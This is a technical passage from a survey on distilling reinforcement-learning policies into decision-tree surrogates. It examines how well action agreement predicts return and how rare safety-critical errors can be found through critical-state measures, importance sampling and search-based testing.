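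They propose comparing the whole distribution of returns using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points each return has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, moving 90% of episodes by 20 points and 10% by 180 points gives a distance of 36. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the CVaRs by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. So if the distance is 2 points, the averages over the worst 10% of episodes differ by at most 20 points. For the worst 1%, the bound is 200 points, which is too loose to guarantee anything in cart-pole.

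A surrogate may need an extra input to match the teacher's distribution of returns. The teacher's actions may depend on earlier events; for instance, it might take fewer risks once it has collected enough points. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in such cases, a surrogate that uses only the current state and time step can match the teacher's average return but not always the spread. They also show that adding the reward collected so far to the inputs always makes an exact match possible, although a small tree may still be too simple to achieve it.

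Estimates of the lower tail are imprecise because they use few episodes. With 100 test episodes, the worst 10% is only ten episodes. The same kind of equivalence test works for CVaR, with an interval computed by resampling episodes, but it needs far more data than a test of the average.

Two policies can have identical return distributions and still differ on individual episodes. If each policy fails on 10 of 100 seeds, they might fail on the same 10, or on two sets of 10 with no seeds in common, so that their outcomes differ on 20 seeds. Running both policies on the same seeds distinguishes these cases, because we can count the seeds on which only one policy fails.

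## Experiments that measured both agreement and return

Some studies have measured both a surrogate's agreement with its teacher and its return. A surrogate can disagree with its teacher in one in twelve states without losing any return if mistakes matter little in the task. Two surrogates with the same agreement can earn very different returns in a harder task.

### Cart-pole and MountainCar

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, built trees in which each question is a short formula that combines several inputs. For cart-pole, they fitted ten trees to a neural network's actions in 10,000 recorded states and tested them on 10,000 others. On average, the trees agreed with the network in 92% of the test states. The researchers then ran one tree with median performance for thousands of episodes, and it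 earned the maximum of 200 points in every episode.

If the tree disagrees with the network equally often in the states it reaches itself, it makes about 16 pushes per episode that the network would not have made. Since no policy can earn more than 200, these pushes cannot have lowered the return on balance. Dhebar and colleagues conclude that some states are not important for control. States with the pole almost upright are probably among them.

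The agreement score does not show how much disagreement the task will tolerate. The same study repeated the cart-pole experiment with less training data:

| Training states | Agreement on test states | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.8% | 95% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 90.6% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 100% |

Between the first two rows, agreement falls by 3 points and completed episodes fall by 44. Some of this may be luck, since the agreement figures are averages over ten trees and each completion rate comes from a single tree.

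Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, found a similarly loose link between agreement and return in a 500-step version of cart-pole. Their teacher was a hand-written controller, and their surrogates were soft trees, in which each question combines all the inputs, with weights, into a probability of going left or right. They also tested cascading trees, where one tree computes a few new features and another uses them to choose the action. They hardened both kinds to make them easier to read, keeping only the input with the largest weight in each question.

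Before hardening, all the trees agreed with the controller in 94% to 97% of states and earned 500 points. Fully hardened cascading trees agreed in 82% to 89% of states but still averaged at least 489 points. Hardened soft trees without the cascade fell to about 50% agreement, the rate expected from guessing between two actions, and earned about 40 points.

In MountainCar, Dhebar and colleagues used a large lookup table as the teacher instead of a network. One of their trees disagreed with the teacher in 8.1% of states but reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes. The disagreements came mainly from one region of positions and velocities, where no simple boundary separates the teacher's three actions. A tree with two formulas cannot reproduce this pattern, but it can reach the goal without doing so. However, someone who studied the tree to understand the teacher would not learn that the teacher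 behaves erratically in that region.

### LunarLander

In LunarLander, a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Its four actions are to fire the main engine, fire the left engine, fire the right engine, or do nothing. Mistakes are harder to undo than in cart-pole, because a crash ends the episode.

Dhebar and colleagues trained trees for this task on two kinds of data. The first was the teacher's states as recorded, and the second was states they selected so that all four actions were about equally common.

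| Training data | Tree depth | Agreement on test states | Completed landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 3 | 76.4% | 14% |
| Balanced | 3 | 66.6% | 42% |
| As recorded | 6 | 81.7% | 48% |
| Balanced | 6 | 71.5% | 93% |

With the same kind of training data, the deeper tree has higher agreement and more landings. But at either depth, balancing the data lowers agreement by about 10 points and greatly increases the number of landings.

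The agreement figures are comparable only if all the trees were tested on states with the same mix of actions. The paper describes the training sets as regular or balanced but does not give the mix in the test sets. In MountainCar, trees trained on balanced data scored 81.5% on their training states and 87.2% on the test states. Trees usually do slightly worse on new states, so the higher test score suggests that the test set had a different and easier mix, probably the recorded mix.

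If so, a made-up example shows how balanced training could produce the LunarLander figures:

| Action | Share of recorded states | Recall, tree from recorded data | Recall, tree from balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| B | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| D | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| **Agreement, recorded mix** | | **81.8%** | **72.0%** |
| **Agreement, balanced mix** | | **60.0%** | **73.8%** |

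The tree from balanced data is less accurate on the most common action and more accurate on the rare ones, so it scores 10 points lower on recorded states but 14 points higher on balanced states. A table of recall for each action would have confirmed this trade-off.

A tree that seldom predicts the rare actions correctly can control the craft well for most of an episode and still fail to land it. Dhebar and colleagues describe a small tree that brought the craft close to the pad and then, in most episodes, kept it hovering above the pad until time ran out.

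The 26-rule tree landed almost as often as its teacher, in 93% of episodes compared with 94%, but it earned an average of 169 points while the teacher earned 247. The researchers then kept only the top few rules of this tree and adjusted the numbers in them to maximize return. With seven rules, the adjusted tree landed in 99% of episodes and earned 235 points. This is good evidence that the adjusted tree could replace the teacher, but we can't infer much about the teacher from it because the researchers don't report how often the two agree.

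Ding and colleagues also tested LunarLander, again with a hand-written controller as the teacher. They report average agreement and return for 24 versions of their trees, which differ in size and in how much of the tree is hardened. Across these versions, the correlation between agreement and return is about 0.77. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between the eight soft versions, which all have at least 85% agreement and positive returns, and the other 16, which are at least partly hardened. Among those 16, the correlation is only about 0.35.

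Two of those 16 have almost the same agreement, 78.0% and 78.1%, but average returns of −127 and 151 points. The standard deviations of these returns are large, 237 and 148 points. If they measure variation among the five training runs, the difference in average return is still about twice its standard error.

*ReShap* reports the clearest LunarLander example of a model with higher agreement earning a lower return. For one network, a decision tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the teacher's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and favors the action with the highest sum, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the teacher's return.

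These percentages may make the gap look larger than it is in points. A good landing in LunarLander is worth roughly 200 to 300 points, so the teacher must have been mediocre if a surrogate could double its return. If the teacher averaged 100 points, the surrogates would have earned about 46 and 198. A weak teacher also explains how a surrogate could earn more by disagreeing with it. For a network trained with another method, logistic regression earned 99.1% of the teacher's return and the tree earned 81.8%.

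The type of surrogate can also make its errors more harmful. *ReShap* tested linear regression surrogates that predict the action's number and round it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. When the evidence is split evenly between left and right, the regression averages 1 and 3 to get 2 and fires the main engine, which may be the one action the teacher would never take there. These surrogates crashed the lander and had negative returns for all three teachers.

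### Larger trees that do no better

In many of these comparisons, larger trees agree with the teacher more often. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, used a traffic simulator to test whether larger trees also perform better. Eleven vehicles drive around a track with junctions, and each chooses among five levels of acceleration. The teachers were two hand-written controllers, one of them a decision tree with 39 leaves. The researchers grew a large tree for each controller and pruned it in stages.

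The trees drove on five tracks, with 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps on each. Collisions and traffic jams counted as failures. Trees of intermediate size failed less often than the largest ones. In a later essay, Bewley describes medium-sized trees as about twice as good at avoiding crashes, even though the largest had more than 99.9% accuracy on test data. That accuracy must be for trees imitating the 39-leaf controller, since no tree matched the other controller in more than about 97.5% of states.

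The result is weaker evidence than it seems because failures were rare. Copies of the 39-leaf controller averaged only one or two failures per 100 episodes. If a medium tree failed 5 times over all five tracks and a large one failed 10 times, the difference could be due to chance, since two trees with the same true failure rate would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time.

The experiment shows that agreement is a poor guide to crashes when almost all the disagreements are harmless. An episode with 11 vehicles and 1,000 steps contains 11,000 decisions, so a tree with 99.9% accuracy would disagree with the controller about 11 times per episode. Yet most episodes end without a failure. Many disagreements were probably small, since the fitting method penalized a tree more for choosing a distant acceleration level than a neighboring one.

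Bewley and colleagues suggest that smaller trees may change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. Alternatively, the controller itself may sometimes cause a crash, in which case a perfect copy would crash just as often and a less faithful one might crash less.

Bewley also cites a 2019 study by Coppens and colleagues, who trained soft trees to copy a network that played a Mario game. As the trees grew, their average reward leveled off about 30% below the network's, and doubling the number of leaves by going from depth 6 to depth 7 did not raise it. Bewley takes this as a sign that fitting for agreement differs from fitting for return, but he gives no agreement figures for these trees. If agreement had also stopped rising at depth 6, the plateau would show only that larger soft trees of this kind copied the network no better.

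Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report returns for a wider range of tasks, though they do not report agreement. They distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated two-legged runner) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
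| Walker2d (simulated two-legged walker) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees performed nearly as well as the teacher on the simple tasks but far worse on the two running and walking robots, which need several finely graded joint torques at every step. Ringer and Tokic attribute the shortfall to the cap on the number of leaves. In LunarLander, the tree outperformed the teacher, but the teacher was performing well below its potential.

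They then pruned the trees in steps, rejecting any step that reduced the measured return too much. In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the return fell from 237 points with 1,024 leaves to 137 with 121 leaves, then recovered to 206 with 32 leaves. They attribute such recoveries to the removal of overfitted branches. Chance may also have contributed, since returns in this task varied by 90 to 160 points between episodes, and rejecting trees with low measured returns favors trees that happened to score well when tested.

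### Different trees from the same data

A high score is not enough when a tree is used to explain a policy, because a second training run may produce a different tree that has the same score but points to different reasons for the same actions. Ding and colleagues measured how much two trees differ by matching each question in one tree to the question in the other with the most similar weights, then averaging the distances between the matched questions. An average of zero means the questions are identical.

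| Task and type of tree | Distance to another run | Distance to a random tree | Distance to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, soft | 0.21 | 0.90 | – |
| Cart-pole, cascading (smaller) | 0.07 | 1.05 | – |
| LunarLander, soft | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| LunarLander, cascading (larger) | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In cart-pole, separate runs produced trees with similar tests at their nodes. In LunarLander, the distance between trees from separate runs was more than half their distance to a random tree. The last column can be calculated because the LunarLander teacher is a set of written rules that can be expressed as a tree, so the correct explanation is known. The larger cascading trees agreed with this teacher in 90.4% of states, but their tests were no closer to the teacher's than to random ones.

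The distance compares weights rather than behavior, and different weights can produce the same actions, especially when inputs are correlated, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of fidelity. Still, someone who reads the tree's questions to learn which inputs the teacher uses would get an answer that depends on the training run. Ding and colleagues conclude that fitting such trees to recorded actions is unsuitable for interpreting the original policy. Their evidence supports this for soft and cascading trees on LunarLander, but less strongly on cart-pole.

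### Surrogates that beat their teacher on a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that relieves overloaded power lines in a simulated grid. The network has 219 possible actions and can reroute power by changing which conductor, or busbar, equipment is connected to inside the grid's 14 substations. An episode runs in five-minute steps for up to three weeks and ends early if the grid fails.

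To fit the surrogates, they collected only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state, they recorded three actions, each drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. One surrogate was a tree with 100 leaves, and the other was a random forest of 100 larger trees that vote. They measured agreement with the network's most probable action on stressed test states.

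| Policy | Agreement | In the teacher's top three | Average return | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | – | – | 1,821 | 3 of 100 |
| Teacher | – | – | 4,530 | 37 of 100 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 5,584 | 59 of 100 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 5,581 | 59 of 100 |

Both surrogates earned about 23% more than the teacher, although the tree briefly overloaded a line in one episode. The difference of 1,054 points is about three times its standard error, so the choice of test episodes is unlikely to explain it, but the result comes from a single trained teacher.

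The tree and the forest differ by 15 points in agreement, but their returns are almost equal. Their episodes also lasted nearly the same total number of steps, 472,802 and 472,804. Policies that often acted differently would be unlikely to produce such similar totals, so the two probably choose nearly the same actions in the states they reach themselves. The gap in agreement would then come from states that the teacher visits and the surrogates rarely reach.

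One of the tree's 100 leaves covers 89.6% of the samples and always picks the same action, which reconfigures substation 8. The other leaves cover the remaining 10.4%. If the test states are distributed like these samples, those leaves contribute at most 10.4 points of the tree's 78.3% agreement with the teacher, and the large leaf contributes at least 67.9. A policy that took this one action in every stressed state would therefore agree with the teacher at least 67.9% of the time, more often than the forest does.

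Dmitruka and Freivalds compare the surrogates only with a policy that does nothing, so it is unclear how much return this single action would earn. Dhebar and colleagues tested trees on a task in which a motor has to swing up a hanging arm with ten links. One tree, adjusted to maximize return, completed 96% of episodes, compared with 86% for the network, yet it applied the same torque at every step in the run they plotted. Much of the surrogates' success on the power grid might likewise come from one or two useful switching actions.

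Randomness in the teacher network could also explain the gain. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was only partly trained and could draw a poor action where several had similar probabilities, while the surrogates always make the same choice in a given state. If the network sampled its actions during the test episodes, as this explanation implies, its return was measured with those sampled actions, whereas the agreement score uses its most probable ones. Testing the network with only its most probable actions would show how much of the 23% gain comes from removing the randomness.

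The surrogates also relied on different inputs than the teacher did. The researchers measured this with permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input and records how much worse the policy's choices become. The teacher depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, and its most important input was the load on line 11. Both surrogates depended most on the grid's topology, meaning which equipment was connected to which busbar.

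How the researchers selected the data may explain part of this difference. Every training state had a heavily loaded line, so the surrogates never had to distinguish a stressed grid from a calm one, which is a large part of what line loads are useful for. The topology also reflects the teacher's earlier switching, so it may help a tree predict the teacher's next action, whether or not the network itself uses the topology this way.

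Dmitruka and Freivalds note that operators think in terms of topology and may find such a tree easier to check, but warn that its rules could fail when the same topology occurs under different electrical conditions. The result is a more direct problem when the tree is used to explain the teacher. An engineer who read the tree would conclude that the network's decisions depend mainly on busbar connections, but permutation importance suggests that they do not.

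### Teachers that are harder to copy

One teacher can be harder to copy than another with the same return. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, trained two networks to a similar standard on each of three tasks. They called a network more robust if it kept its return with more random noise added to its Q-values. They then fitted trees that predict these Q-values, with a linear formula in each leaf, and used the trees to choose actions. The table gives their results for trees pruned both during and after fitting.

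| Task | Teacher | Median error in Q-values | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Less robust | 1.13 | 15 | 500 |
| Cart-pole | More robust | 1.34 | 75 | 500 |
| MountainCar | Less robust | 138 | −200 | −147 |
| MountainCar | More robust | 462 | −154 | −141 |
| Acrobot | Less robust | 25 | −397 | −78 |
| Acrobot | More robust | 22 | −348 | −75 |

In all three tasks, the tree copied from the more robust network earned a higher return, though for Acrobot this depended on how the researchers pruned the trees. In cart-pole and MountainCar, the tree with the higher return also had the larger error in its Q-values. This can happen because the action depends only on the order of the Q-values. Adding 100 to all of them leaves the action unchanged, while a small error can change it by reversing the order of two nearly equal values. Q-value error therefore cannot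 substitute for action agreement, which the study does not report.

The measure of robustness has a similar weakness. MountainCar gives a reward of −1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, true Q-values must lie between −100 and 0. A median error of 462 means the network, the tree or both produced values far outside this range. A network with inflated Q-values can tolerate more noise simply because the gaps between its values are larger. The experiment used one pair of networks per task, so it cannot separate robustness from other differences between the two networks. Green and Sheppard's explanation is that the tree's errors lead to states where the less robust network never learned to act well, which would be compounding error.

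The fitting method also affects agreement and return. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* compares its method, FIPE, with DAgger and VIPER on three small StarCraft II battles. FIPE's trees agreed with the teacher more often in all three and had the best win rate and reward in most comparisons. The advantage in agreement was clear in a battle where two weak units have to cooperate against a strong one and a single mistake can be irreversible. The paper suggests that VIPER does worse because it discards many low-weight states, including some that the tree needs to handle sudden changes in the fight.

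In these battles, unlike in LunarLander, higher agreement went with higher return. The fidelity term in FIPE's objective may not have caused this, because FIPE also keeps up to ten candidate trees and repeatedly tests them against one another. The paper's overall score averages agreement with scaled reward, so a high value for one can hide a low value for the other.

### What predicts each kind of gap

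An agreement score from one task is a poor guide to another. At about 82%, cart-pole surrogates came close to the maximum return, while a LunarLander tree landed in fewer than half its episodes. Four conditions account for most of the gaps:

| Condition | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Later actions can correct a wrong one, or the teacher's choice hardly matters | Full return despite many disagreements | Cart-pole, MountainCar |
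| Rare actions decide the outcome | High agreement but low return | LunarLander trees fitted to recorded data |
| The teacher is undertrained or acts partly at random | The surrogate can earn more than the teacher | LunarLander in *ReShap*, possibly the power grid |
| Surrogates share a few useful actions and soon reach the same states | Different agreement but equal return | Power grid, tree and forest |

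The LunarLander trees of Dhebar and colleagues fit the second condition best, but without recall for each action, this explanation is still an inference. The power-grid study has neither a constant-action policy nor a teacher without randomness, so its results cannot separate the third condition from the effect of one good action. The traffic study has too few failures to rank its trees reliably. Ringer and Tokic's results and Bewley's account of the Mario trees include no agreement figures, so a low return there could come from many disagreements or from a few that each reduced return sharply. Logging each disagreement in the surrogate's own episodes, along with how much it reduced return, would distinguish these two cases.

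## Disagreement in rare and safety-relevant states

A log of disagreements covers only the states that occur during testing. If a hazard is rare enough, a surrogate can mishandle it every time with almost no effect on its agreement or return. To find such errors, researchers need either far more test episodes or a way to seek out the states where errors do harm.

### Why averages miss rare errors

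Suppose a hazard appears in one episode in 1,000 and lasts for 5 of that episode's 1,000 steps, and the surrogate takes the wrong action at each of those steps. The hazard then accounts for

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{5}{1{,}000}=0.000005$$

of all states, so the errors lower action agreement by 0.0005 percentage points. A score of 99% becomes 98.9995%.

The effect on return is also small. If all episodes normally earn about the same return and rewards are never negative, losing all the return from the hazard episodes lowers the average by 0.1%. For a cart-pole controller that averages 185 points, that is about 0.2 points, well below the standard error of 1 point in the earlier comparison, even though that comparison used 4,000 test episodes per policy.

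A short test will probably not include the hazard. The chance that the hazard occurs in none of 100 episodes is $0.999^{100}$, or 90%. Farooq and Iqbal took 100,000 training pairs from 1,000 episodes of their drone simulation, so their 20,000 validation pairs amount to about 200 episodes. If those were 200 complete episodes, there would be an 82% chance that none included a hazard this rare.

The number of episodes needed follows from the same calculation. If a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

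$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, if a tree runs for $n$ episodes without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode ends in failure, the same claim takes more than 4,700 episodes. If someone repairs the tree after a failure, the count starts again because the repaired tree is a different policy.

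Running ordinary episodes until a failure appears is impractical for very reliable policies. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, about 330,000 episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

### Which states are critical

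A more efficient approach is to concentrate on critical states, where the choice of action matters a lot for return or safety. There are several ways to measure how much it matters.

Three measures of a state's importance use the teacher's Q-values. VIPER weights each state by the gap between the teacher's action and the worst action. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses the gap between the best action and the average of all actions. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes the gap between the best action and the second best. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) instead ignores reward and calculates how much the choice of action changes the best remaining chance of staying safe.

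These measures can rank the same states very differently. The table gives invented values for a car with four possible actions:

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best | Change in chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car on the left | 100, 98, 98, 0 | 100 | 26 | 2 | 100% |
| Highway exit | 100, 60, 60, 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 0% |
| Obstacle ahead, both sides clear | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
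| Stop sign on an empty road | 100, 99, 97, 96 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The gap to the second-best action ranks the highway exit first and the obstacle last, because swerving left and swerving right are equally good. The gap to the average ranks the obstacle first. All three reward-based measures give the stop sign little importance, because driving through it saves time and earns slightly more reward. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) use the same example in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* to show that an episode can earn a high reward and still contain a safety fault.

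Q-values are also only estimates. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) therefore measure criticality by experiment in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They save the simulator's state, replace the policy's next $n$ actions with random ones, let the policy resume, and average the loss of return over many runs. For $n=1$ and a greedy policy with correct Q-values, this equals the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average Q-value across actions. Larger values of $n$ also reveal states where one mistake is harmless but several in a row are not.

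This procedure is too slow to use while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues use it to calibrate faster measures such as Q-value gaps. From a fast measure, they estimate a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses came in just the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, but a test limited to those moments would still miss more than half of the losses. Grushin and colleagues also note that earlier evaluations of criticality measures mostly penalized false alarms and tended not to account for critical states that a measure missed.

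A surrogate's errors, however, are systematic. If one of ten actions in a state loses 100 points and the others lose nothing, a random action loses 10 points on average, but a tree whose leaf always picks the bad action loses 100 every time.

Huang and colleagues also count a state as critical if the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions. This measure is simple to compute but depends on the training method. Ordinary training can make a network nearly certain everywhere, which would make every state critical. They used a training method that rewards randomness where the choice of action matters little, but still found Q-values more reliable.

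Any measure based on the teacher can miss hazards that the teacher has not learned to recognize. If a driving network has not learned that red lights matter, its Q-values at a red light may be almost equal, and the state will not count as critical. The remedy is to have experts name the important situations, which works well when people agree. In Huang and colleagues' study of Pong, participants agreed that two of six states were critical. In both, the paddle was running out of time to reach the ball. Experts may also overlook hazards in less familiar tasks, so it is sensible to combine their list with states chosen by a safety measure.

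### Agreement in critical states

For a set $C$ of critical states, restricted agreement counts only the test states that belong to $C$. A more general version gives each state a weight $w(s)$:

$$\hat A_C = \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \in C} \mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\}}{\text{number of test states in } C}, \qquad \hat A_w = \frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\}}{\sum_i w(s_i)}$$

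The two are equal if $w$ is 1 in critical states and 0 elsewhere.

Weighting alone barely changes the agreement score when the states that matter are very rare. Suppose the surrogate that always errs in the hazard matches the teacher in 99% of other states. With a weight of 1,000 for hazard states and 1 for the rest, its weighted agreement is still 98.5%. Agreement restricted to hazard states is 0%, which is much more informative and therefore worth reporting separately.

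Restricted agreement also needs its own sample size, counted in separate encounters with a hazard. A surrogate that matches the teacher throughout ten independent encounters could still disagree with it in up to 26% of such encounters, at 95% confidence.

### The overloaded power line

In the power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, their high-scoring tree made an error that neither restricted agreement nor return revealed. In one test episode, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly pushed a power line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows temporary overloads, so the episode continued.

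Experts might well choose the stressed states in which Dmitruka and Freivalds measured agreement, but this set includes both lines at 86%, which need attention, and lines at 120%, which are already overloaded. If the overload lasted three steps, it occupied 0.05% of the episode's 6,048 steps. The researchers noticed it because they plotted the load on the busiest line. They show such plots for three episodes, so we don't know how often the tree overloads lines in the other 97, or whether the network does so more or less often than the tree.

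The tree may not distinguish finely enough between similar states. Restarting the simulator just before the overload, with the neural network in control, would show whether the network avoids it. For the overall comparison, counting the steps each policy spends above 100% and above 120% load would be more useful than another agreement score.

### Making rare events common in the test

When a simulator can create a hazard on purpose, testers can include it as often as they like. The raw failure rate is then too high, but importance sampling corrects it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of starting conditions $x$ in ordinary use, and $q(x)$ their probability in the test. If $C_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

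$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

Conditions that the test includes too often get a small weight, and those it includes too rarely get a large one. In the expected value, $q$ cancels out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\Pr(\text{failure}\mid x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\Pr(\text{failure}\mid x)$$

This is the true failure rate, so the estimate is unbiased, as long as every condition in which the policy can fail has some chance of being tested.

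Suppose the hazard occurs in 1 in 1,000 ordinary episodes but in 500 of 1,000 test episodes. Each hazard episode then has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If the surrogate fails in 200 of the 500 hazard episodes and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is $200 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 2,500. Ordinary testing would need about 625,000 episodes to estimate the rate this precisely. The same method estimates ordinary action agreement if $C_i$ is instead the share of matching steps in episode $i$ and all episodes are equally long.

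Testers rarely know in advance which starting conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in its training. To search for a failure, they drew many ordinary starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of condition $x$ and $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure, then weighted the results to correct for the changed sampling.

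| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. For the humanoid, finding a failure took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

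Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training often found failures faster than random testing did, but it found none for one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle those cases.

The main risk is that the predictor misses a type of failure. The test then rarely includes the conditions that cause it, and the estimate will usually be too low. This is a particular concern for a surrogate, since a tree may fail where the teacher never did, even early in the teacher's training. The earlier trees that DAgger produces would probably be a better source of failure examples. To compare a surrogate with its teacher, one can run both from each starting condition and count only the episodes where the surrogate fails and the teacher does not.

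### Importance-driven testing

Pranger and colleagues' method applies to a single deterministic policy. It requires a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a safety requirement, such as avoiding collisions with a probability of at least 95%. It works as follows:

1. For each state, calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe that any policy could achieve. These are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates.
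2. Mark a state as safe if even the pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, and as unsafe if even the optimistic estimate falls short.
3. Rank the states by how much the choice of action changes the optimistic estimate.
4. Look up the policy's actions in the highest-ranked states, and delete all other actions in those states from the model.
5. Recalculate the estimates and repeat until they are close together everywhere.

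In a state where going left is always safe and going right is safe 30% of the time, the optimistic estimate is 100% and the pessimistic estimate is 30%. Once the tester learns that the policy goes left, both estimates become 100%. States that are safe whatever the policy does never need a query.

In a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Without the ranking, the same method had to query the policy in almost every state. In a drone task with 25,517 states, Pranger and colleagues tested policies designed for five levels of wind disturbance. At the two highest levels, they found 15 and 775 states in which the policy was unsafe although safe behavior was possible. For one of the policies, testing took 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 seconds without it.

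For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, researchers grouped similar important states and tested 20% of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but a group could pass even if it contained an unsafe state that wasn't tested. Without grouping, the method proves its results for every state in the model, though not for anything the model leaves out.

One could compare a surrogate with its teacher by running the method on both with the same model. The most important result would be the set of states that are safe under the teacher but unsafe under the surrogate. The comparison does not require the two to choose the same actions, because different actions can be equally safe. Looking up actions takes little time, only 0.02 of the 270 seconds in the drone task. A stochastic teacher would need a greedy version, because Pranger and colleagues leave stochastic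 policies to future work.

### Search-based testing

If there is no model but the simulator can return to earlier states, a search can find dangerous situations directly. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Córdoba et al., 2022) uses this approach to test agents that play Super Mario Bros. A simple program, not the agent, explores the game by trying one action after another. When Mario dies, the program returns to an earlier state and tries a different action, continuing until it reaches the end of the level.

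Tappler and colleagues call a point on the successful route a boundary state if the search had gone down a dead end from there. In a boundary state, Mario can still survive, but at least one action can lead to a position from which death is certain. To test the agent, they replay the program's moves up to a boundary state, hand control to the agent, and check whether it survives the next 40 steps. Other tests start slightly earlier or later, or force the agent through every combination of a few actions near the boundary.

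The least safe agent failed about 38% of the basic tests, and the safest failed 10%. Starting tests slightly earlier or later exposed failures that the basic tests had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster. Across agents and stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and average reward was −0.7, so reward accounted for only about half of the variation in failure rate.

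The method was built for single policies, but it is easy to apply to a pair because the boundary states do not depend on the agent. Researchers can run the same tests on the teacher and the surrogate, then investigate the cases where only the surrogate fails.

Zolfagharian and colleagues search for whole episodes instead. Their method, STARLA, keeps a collection of episodes and joins the start of one to the end of another at states where the agent's Q-values are nearly the same. It also makes small changes to individual states. It favors episodes with low reward, a high predicted probability of a fault, or actions the agent was unsure about.

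In cart-pole, where a fault meant running off the track, STARLA found an average of 2,367 faulty episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of episodes. In MountainCar, the figures were 466 and 390. Each search took between one and one and a half hours. This advantage is small compared with Uesato and colleagues' results, probably because these faults were common. About a third of the random cart-pole episodes were faulty, so there was little need for a guided search. To test a surrogate, one could change the search to favor episodes in which the surrogate does worse than the teacher.

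### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. It suits distillation well because it doesn't require knowing the correct action.

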